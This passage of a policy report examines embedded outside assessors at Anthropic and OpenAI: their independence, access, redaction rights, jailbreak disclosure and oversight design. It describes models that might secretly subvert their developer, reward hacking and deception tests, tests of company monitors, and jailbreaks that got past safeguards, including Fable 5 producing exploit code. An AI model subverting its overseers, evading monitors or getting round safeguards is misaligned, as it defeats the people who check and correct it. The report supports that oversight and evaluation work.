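METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR's defenders can cite this as evidence of its independence, since it removes one of the most direct pressures found in Gujarat. But Barnes also explained that METR has to compete with those companies for staff, which makes it expensive to run and increases its need for donors.

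*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Some of Gyges' complaint is therefore about Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. But METR now has employee-like access and publishes verdicts on risk, so the old disclaimer no longer covers much of what it does.

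METR's recent record is mildly reassuring. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and a fully captured assessor would probably have kept quiet. But the two agreed on the larger question of catastrophic risk, so the disagreement didn't test whether METR would publish something seriously damaging.

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials respond to complaints about social ties by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees are well suited to evaluate models. This is true, and it explains why the conflicts are hard to avoid. An Anthropic employee who recently moved to METR brings knowledge that an outsider might take months to acquire, but also friendships at the company. Large contractors such as Booz Allen have fewer links to this community, but they evaluate AI systems for paying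 clients.

Disclosure is easy, and Gyges praises METR's candor. Readers who learn that a staff member has a friend at the company can treat the report with suspicion, but they can't tell how much to discount it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. METR should accept, since an outside review would be more convincing than its own account and would cost little compared with an assessment.

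Rotation could limit the friendships that Chiodo worries about. If embedded staff changed every six months, fewer of them would grow close to the people they assess, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. Staggering the rotations would ensure that someone there always knows the systems. Rotating staff within METR would not change its donors or its dependence on future access.

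Charnock and colleagues suggest having non-embedded colleagues of the embedded assessors review the findings. This would keep some of the embedded team's knowledge while adding people who aren't part of the company's social life. The reviewers would need to see the evidence, however, and some of David Rein's METR colleagues received only a redacted account of his work at Anthropic. Because the reviewers would share the embedded team's employer, donors and social circle, they would also be a better check on cultural capture than on financial influence.

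A more ambitious answer is to make conclusions depend less on anyone's private judgment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also wants evidence about risk to be public. An assessor's friendships would matter much less if readers could check the evidence, but at present readers often can't. Anthropic redacted important evidence from the report on its pace of research, for example, and METR could give readers only general descriptions of it.

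## How do current arrangements at AI companies measure up?

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, on terms that are partly public. Evaluators, researchers and governments have published criteria that help to judge those terms.

### The evaluators' criteria

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), has rules on independence that cover, among other things, where an evaluator's staff work and whether a competitor of the assessed company owns part of the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose such ownership but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Ownership by a competitor is a real possibility, since Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors.

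Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence evaluators. That is true, but no standard for evaluators could prevent this while the company decides whom to invite.

In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter about embedded assessment in particular, with more than 100 signatories. The first three conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) are:

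1. Independence: Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or give them any reward that depends on the findings.
2. Variety: Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
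3. Openness: Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and the company actively helps them to be.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The table applies the AI Assurance Levels, the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose for rating audits, to the imaginary company's biological-weapons filter. The examples in the last column are not part of the proposal.

| Level | What it adds | What the assessor of the filter might do |
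|---|---|---|
| 1 | Findings about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Test the filter, and accept the company's word that every product uses it |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Check the filter's settings and coverage in internal records, and interview the staff who review alerts |
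| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Examine every route to the model, including internal ones, and test whether the records are accurate |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Establish that nobody altered the records or swapped in a better filter for the test |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the few leading companies. They also want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

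### The governments' guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026 it completed its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which AISI says is meant to support the growing number of third-party evaluators. The guide covers tests that software can run and grade, mostly tests of what a model can do.

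The guide leaves out safeguard testing, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Those tasks are most of what assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are there to do, so the guide can't be used to grade the arrangements as a whole.

Some of its advice also applies here. Evaluators should record whether a model's safeguards were on or off during a test, and why. They should keep complete logs, and when an AI model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgments. They should also set some questions aside for the final results. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with four, use 146 to improve the test instructions, and report results only on the other 50. If evaluators tune and report on the same questions, the score partly reflects instructions that happen to suit those questions. A red team has a similar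 problem if it refines an attack on 50 harmful requests and then reports how well the attack works on the same 50.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a place to work, and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is close to access parity. Amodei also promised embedded evaluators a broad role. In the passage that Gyges quotes, he wanted them to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models.

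METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories that Anthropic defined in advance. However, Anthropic also decides which passages fall into those categories, so it can choose how strictly they limit its redactions. In its assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR described a broader right for Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

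In that assessment, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, although METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked the company about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the committee could not have the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company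 was still assessing.

Members of Parliament can read METR's conclusions that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. They can't examine most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish that evidence, but the reason is weaker when applied to showing it to a few legislators in confidence, even allowing for leaks.

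Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

### The four pilots at OpenAI

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

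- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will test whether OpenAI's models secretly work against its intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. OpenAI has set out four claims for them to check: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
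- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look in particular for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the company's monitoring.
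- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises all four choices but says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, that part is supplementation. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent verdict. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire an obvious conflict of interest as an assessor.

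The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest. Its sources are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, and the accounts of METR's work at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
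| Scope | Safety practices, incidents and training, under Amodei's pledge | Whether models work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the same pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and their written reasoning, with selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
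| Payment | No fee, under METR's usual policy | Unclear | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Approval of the assessor's staff | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI must approve them |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information |
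| Results on internal-only models | Anthropic can redact non-public details | Apollo can test some unreleased models, but its right to publish the results is unclear | Transluce can test at least one, but can't publish the results |
| What employees say | Unclear | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | Unclear |
| Disputes | Anthropic decides what belongs in a category | OpenAI has a common procedure for its assessors | Disputes go to OpenAI's contact person, then to executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

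OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is useful when it gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but the company could also use one to hold back a report until after a product launch, when acting on the findings would matter less.

Transluce's terms have two good features that any company could copy. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI's executives can't keep an embarrassing passage from the people who oversee them. Transluce will also report every request it made for more access, whether OpenAI granted it, and how any refusal affected the conclusions.

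OpenAI's power to approve the assessor's staff is more worrying. It can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will read its most sensitive files. But it could also use this power to reject a known critic. The assessor could reduce this risk by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the general reason for each rejection.

### Which criteria the arrangements meet

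| Criterion | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI company owns the assessor or pays it by result | Met | Met by METR and Transluce, unclear for Apollo Research and Goodfire |
| The assessor has full editorial control | Partly met | Partly met |
| Several organizations bring different expertise | Met, but with unequal access | Met, but with little overlap |
| Methods, access and terms are public | Partly met | Mostly met by Apollo Research and Transluce |
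| Access goes beyond level 1 | Probably met | Met in narrow areas |
| The assessment covers risks across the company | Too early to judge | Not met |

The table leaves out AEF-1 because compliance depends on details, such as individual assessors' jobs and shareholdings, that are hard to judge from an announcement. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document its conditions in its final report.

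Accenture is less independent than METR. Besides being paid for the evaluation, it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. The Forum's letter rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company, and this partnership seems to be the kind of business that rule is meant to exclude.

Companies understandably find it hardest to accept giving assessors full editorial control. A redacted report can still be honest if the assessor can describe what is missing. But the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models goes further than redaction because it removes whole findings, and it would cover the kind of model that most needs outside scrutiny. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal-only model, and METR still published a detailed account of their behavior. Under its terms,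 Transluce could not publish results from testing a similar model in December.

Both companies have enough evaluators to meet the letter's call for several. The letter also calls for the public to hear where evaluators disagree, which can happen only if two of them examine the same thing. At OpenAI, METR's planned test of monitoring partly overlaps with Apollo's question about whether subversion would be detectable. Otherwise, each organization will be the only outside source on its subject. At Anthropic, Accenture or SecureBio may be unable to challenge METR's conclusions because METR has greater access.

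The assessors have more time than was usual before. Transluce's six weeks come to 30 working days, although they include Christmas and New Year. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI if they all work full-time. Serious work on training records would be hard with much less time.

Even when assessors have enough time and access, their results may be hard for others to compare. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She also warned that testing only a model can miss the effect of the software that runs it as an agent. An assessor can address this by testing the agents that employees use. Repeating another team's test at a second company is much harder, since neither company is likely to share its weights.

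None of the arrangements has yet been shown to meet level 2. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes deep enough, but its first major report under the new access was about the pace of research, so it is too early to say how much of the company METR will cover. OpenAI's pilots concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they address unintended behavior but mostly leave out the other three kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list. For example, a filter that stops ChatGPT users from getting help with biological weapons is outside the stated focus of all four pilots. Starting with internal agents makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, but even if every pilot had a good result, the public would learn very little about OpenAI's protection against misuse.

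### What employees can tell an assessor

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo assessor that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the monitor's logs confirm this, Apollo can publish it. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests that it happened. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish what the engineer said.

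This rule has a reasonable purpose, because people misremember, and a casual remark shouldn't become a public finding without a check. Formal confirmation also gives the public a statement to hold OpenAI to. But attestation works worst for the most damaging information, because a company has the most reason not to confirm it.

OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can speak to freely. NPR reports that when an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee couldn't report a problem in confidence, because the company would know about the contact first. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list.

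A dispute at OpenAI in October makes these rules more sensitive. On October 9 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

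The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't establish who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job includes talking to an outside assessor can still break a rule about what to share. Other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an outside assessor, and some of them will presumably say less.

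An employee on OpenAI's approved list at least knows that conversations with assessors are allowed, which may be safer than relying on an informal understanding. But the list gives no such assurance to employees who aren't on it. A better rule would let anyone at the company speak privately to an assessor about safety and protect them from dismissal for doing so, while still requiring the assessor to keep commercial secrets.

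### Short of employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The pilots don't provide it, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Slack messages often explain what formal records leave out. At the imaginary company, for example, the settings would show that someone had made the filter less sensitive, but the reason might appear only in a message to a colleague.

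In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testers need the same access as employees, partly because severe problems can arise inside a company long before a model's release. It said that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with "scoped rules of access". The pilot covers training and internal use, which meets part of Apollo's argument. It falls short of the rest, and the word "Towards" in the announcement's title suggests that Apollo knows this.

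OpenAI presents the pilots as a beginning. It told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply about standards is only partly convincing. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter was two months old by then, and Anthropic had already given METR broader access. But the letter's main conditions concern independence and openness more than the depth of access, and nobody has much experience of running these assessments. OpenAI has good reason to start with a few weeks and a few models, especially with four organizations arriving at about the same time, but Altman's promise didn't mention a narrow first phase.

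Mowshowitz similarly is glad that OpenAI is running the pilots voluntarily, but thinks they don't meet Altman's pledge. He finds it telling that OpenAI described them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning the stronger pledge Altman made on September 12. He hopes the pilots will lead to full access. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

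The follow-up with Transluce should show whether he is right to hope. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Before then, Transluce's report on the pilot should list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's description of the pilot as a first phase will look fair if the second agreement includes most of what was refused in the first. If OpenAI refuses the same requests again, it will be hard to see the pilots as a step toward the access Altman promised.

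## What should happen when an assessor finds a weakness?

Suppose the two biology graduates testing the imaginary company's chatbot find a reliable way past its safeguards on their ninth day. Their method would help the company's engineers, but it would also help anyone who wants to make a pathogen. The assessor has to decide whom to tell, how much and when, while the company has to decide whether the chatbot can stay in use in the meantime.

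### From discovery to repair

As in any round of iterative assessment, the developer should hear first, in private. How quickly it must act depends on how serious the weakness is, and companies have had no common way to judge that. After a dispute with the US government in June 2026, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria:

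- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- Breadth: how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could obtain it

The graduates' method would score low on discoverability because nobody else knows it. If someone posted it online, the score would jump even though the chatbot hadn't changed. The developer should therefore keep rescoring a weakness until it is fixed.

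While engineers work on the repair, the developer can keep the product running, block the affected type of request, limit access to vetted customers, or withdraw the product. In the earlier example of attacks on small businesses, the model could run unprotected for at most 38 days a year without exceeding the damage limit. If the engineers expect the repair to take 60 days, the developer has to restrict access for at least 22 of them. It should do so at the start, because the repair may finish early.

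### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

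Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

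The finding went through a private report, a repair and a government retest, but the government restricted the model before the parties had agreed on how serious the weakness was. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension prevented little harm, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The suspension also hurt users. Steptoe, a law firm, warned that companies relying on a single model had seen how it could disappear without notice.

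### What to tell the public

The assessor can publish once the developer has had time to respond. Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure, and the table shows each level applied to the graduates' finding.

| Level | What the public would learn | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Developers may agree to more reviews | The developer faces no public pressure to make repairs |
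| A statement | Who reviewed the chatbot, why and when | It reveals almost nothing sensitive | Readers may assume that the chatbot passed |
| A summary | That the safeguards failed within the required month, with the assessor's access, main doubts and recommendations | It takes less time to write and check | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods in general terms, the supporting evidence and the open questions | Outsiders can judge the reasoning | It takes more work, and sensitive details are more likely to slip through |

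Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. They also want the developer to publish a response that lists the recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and explains why it is declining the others. Publishing this response would make it much harder for a company to acknowledge the recommendations and then do nothing about them.

If a developer used an exit clause to block the findings, the public would still learn that a review took place. Readers who knew about the clause could reasonably suspect bad news when a statement mentioned the review but not its findings, while other readers might be reassured. An assessor who accepts such a clause should therefore disclose it before the work begins.

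### Openness and safety

Publishing a method too early can do far more harm than the original weakness. Suppose two attackers a month would discover the graduates' method independently, and 300 would copy it if someone published it. If the developer fixes the weakness within a month of a private report, about two attackers get through. If the developer faces no deadline and takes two years, about 48 get through, and customers spend those two years thinking the safeguards work.

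Even 48 is far fewer than 300, so publishing the full method when a deadline passes could be worse than publishing nothing. The assessor can instead publish that a serious weakness exists, how long the developer has known about it, and whether a retest has confirmed a repair. This would pressure the developer without giving attackers the method, though they would still learn that there is something to find.

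The Canadian AI Safety Institute reaches a similar position in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department that houses it. Evaluators should by default be as open as possible. At a minimum, they should share:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the method, including who or what graded the answers
- the version and settings of the system
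- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

The institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Evaluators should withhold dangerous test material, jailbreak methods that could help attackers, and test questions that developers might train on. The institute would decide how much detail each audience gets. The developer may need everything about the graduates' attack, while trusted bodies such as government institutes could get sensitive details under suitable controls. The public would get a general description. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the test from that description, but a government institute could repeat it for them.

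### Showing what a redaction hides

Developers can also remove material from a report, and readers need to know whether the missing parts affect the conclusions. METR stated on the cover of its Hugging Face investigation that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe the gap, METR would have said so in that statement.

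The private version of that report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotes, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, which let readers tell the paraphrases from the agents' own words.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged Anthropic's redactions to the report. It asked what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR accepted all five redactions as reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. It also marked the places where private information from Anthropic had led it to drop or soften a criticism. Without these marks, readers could not tell a criticism that METR never had from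 one that Anthropic had answered in private.

Readers still have to trust the assessor's judgment of what is important. In a fuller statement, the assessor would name each conclusion that depends on hidden evidence and say whether the public evidence alone would support it.

### When the developer doesn't act

The graduates' finding may reach an engineer who is too busy to deal with it, or a manager who doesn't want to delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on where the finding goes next.

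1. A senior safety employee receives every finding and is accountable for the response. At Anthropic this could be the Responsible Scaling Officer.
2. The board or another oversight body hears about serious or unresolved findings. Examples are the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic.
3. A government body receives a largely unredacted report in exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety.

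The safety employee can act fastest, but may have reasons to play down bad news or lack the authority to delay a profitable product. A board has that authority, but will be a weak check if its members defer to the chief executive. If the company's leaders refuse to fix the weakness, only a government might be able to force them to. Charnock and colleagues leave reporting to a government out of their starting recommendations and treat it as a priority for later, because developers may refuse voluntary assessments that could lead to such a report.

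They also leave open what should trigger each step. Missed deadlines would make good triggers because they are hard to dispute. For example, a weakness could be reported to the board if the developer hasn't fixed it within 30 days or refuses a retest. Once the assessment is over, the assessor may not know whether the developer has met a deadline, so the contract should require the developer to report its progress.

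Individual assessors may also need to go outside these channels. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights and to protect assessors from retaliation by the developer or by their own employer.

### Researchers without a contract

People the developer never hired will find many of the weaknesses, and they often have nowhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

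Even well-known developers can be hard to reach. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programs for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent.

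Software security has a better-established system, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, often a few months, and the researcher can then publish. Since 1988 a center at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC, has passed reports to every affected company and coordinated the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI. It would vet the people submitting reports, grade severity by one standard, and publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix flaws.

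A clearinghouse would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Researchers therefore have to contact each company separately, using forms with 7 to 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues built a single form, with six required fields, that can send one report to many recipients. Following a 2025 paper led by Longpre, it accepts flaws of every kind, including ones that involve no attacker. The tool doesn't store reports by default, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves.

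Researchers also face legal risk, since looking for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. A 2024 proposal, also led by Longpre, would protect researchers from account suspension as well. At a workshop that year, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover security testing and should explicitly extend to testing for problems such as bias and harmful outputs, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

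Developers have reasons to be cautious. A request for help with a pathogen looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a terrorist, and a terrorist can claim to be a researcher. To address this, a safe harbor could require researchers to register before testing the most dangerous subjects, stop once they have shown a weakness exists, and report it promptly. A developer's promise also can't override criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children can be illegal even as evidence of a flaw, so Longpre and colleagues' form directs those reports to the appropriate authorities.

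Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure program, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even where Google is right, the time a repair takes is a reason to start it early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone prove negligence in court. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, but a company worried about lawsuits would have that incentive.

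Anthropic's program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that more open terms are practical. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the program pays no rewards, and Anthropic set it up only after the government had intervened.

### Should an assessor be able to stop a release?

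An assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI can report a weakness, retest it and escalate it, but the company still decides whether to release the model, so critics can fairly ask what the assessment achieves.

In its review of the sabotage report, for example, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of Anthropic's supporting arguments weak. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence therefore rested partly on evidence that existed only because the model had been released. If METR had reached the opposite conclusion, millions of people could already have been using the model.

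Persuasion may also fail when a lot of money is at stake. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The model went offline only after an order.

Assessors without a veto have still changed what developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI have each repaired flaws within a day of hearing about them. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic risk report. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR promised a further review if the final text contained other changes that affected its opinion.

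One reader of METR's Hugging Face report wanted companies to be required, by law if necessary, to give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB can demand evidence after a plane crash, but it can't ground a plane. It publishes findings and recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides what to do about them. An assessor could likewise have a legal right to evidence without the power to stop a release.

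The main argument against a veto is that it could stop all releases. During the suspension, Anthropic warned that the government's standard could halt all new releases by leading developers, as *Anthropic Says US Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The company was defending its own product, but the AI Security Institute's results support the warning, since the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. This is a good argument against stopping a release over any weakness at all, but it doesn't rule out a veto limited to weaknesses above an agreed severity.

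A private assessor would still be a poor choice to hold that veto. It would face intense lobbying, and a small nonprofit that wrongly blocked a release would answer to nobody outside its own board. Developers might also hide more from an assessor that could block their releases. It would be better for the assessor to judge whether the safeguards meet a requirement and for someone more accountable to decide what follows.

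While assessments remain voluntary, the developer will usually decide how to respond to a weakness, but it can commit itself in advance. Its contract with the assessor could require it to hold back a release until a retest shows that any severe weakness has been fixed. If it released the model anyway, its chief executive would have to sign and publish the reasons. This would not prevent a release, but the developer's customers, its board and any regulator would know that it had overruled its assessor.

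## Who should appoint, pay and oversee assessors, and what does the law require?

Even if a developer promises to hold back a release until its safeguards pass a retest, it still chose the assessor and can choose another next year. Someone else could choose the assessor, pay it, or both. CDT lists recent proposals ranging from embedding outsiders in AI companies to having a government body approve AI systems before release.

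### Five designs

The table compares five ways of organizing assessment.

| Design | Access | Independence | Skill | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contracts | Whatever the developer offers | Weak, because the developer can replace the assessor | The developer can hire the best people available | Only what the contract provides |
| Licensed private verifiers | Whatever the law or the contract guarantees | Better if a regulator polices conflicts of interest, but developers may still choose among verifiers | Depends on how well the license tests it | The regulator can withdraw a verifier's license |
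| Assessors assigned by a third body and paid from a pooled fund | Needs the developer's consent unless a law requires access | Strong against pressure from one company, weaker against all of them together | Draws on the same few experts | The fund can publicize a refusal but can't overrule it |
| Public inspectorate | The law can guarantee it | Free of commercial pressure but exposed to political pressure | Governments must compete with AI companies for staff | The inspectorate can order changes or block a product, if the law allows |
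| Insurers or large customers | A condition of the policy or purchase | They want the truth about their own risk | They have to hire it | Higher premiums or lost sales |

Voluntary contracts can start quickly because they don't require a law. Anthropic, for example, gave METR employee-like access a month after promising it. The developer and assessor can also revise the terms as they learn. But a developer with poor safeguards can decline to sign.

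Licensing would leave assessment to private firms but add a regulator. Some proposals call the licensed firms independent verification organizations and would have them certify models against specific claims or requirements. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that Congress created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues expect it to adapt as fast as the private sector does.

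If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the verifiers may compete for clients by being lenient, and a strict firm may lose business. Pollution auditors in Gujarat risked losing their certification if they filed false reports, but many still did so while the plants they audited chose and paid them. Licensing helps most when the developer doesn't choose its own verifier.

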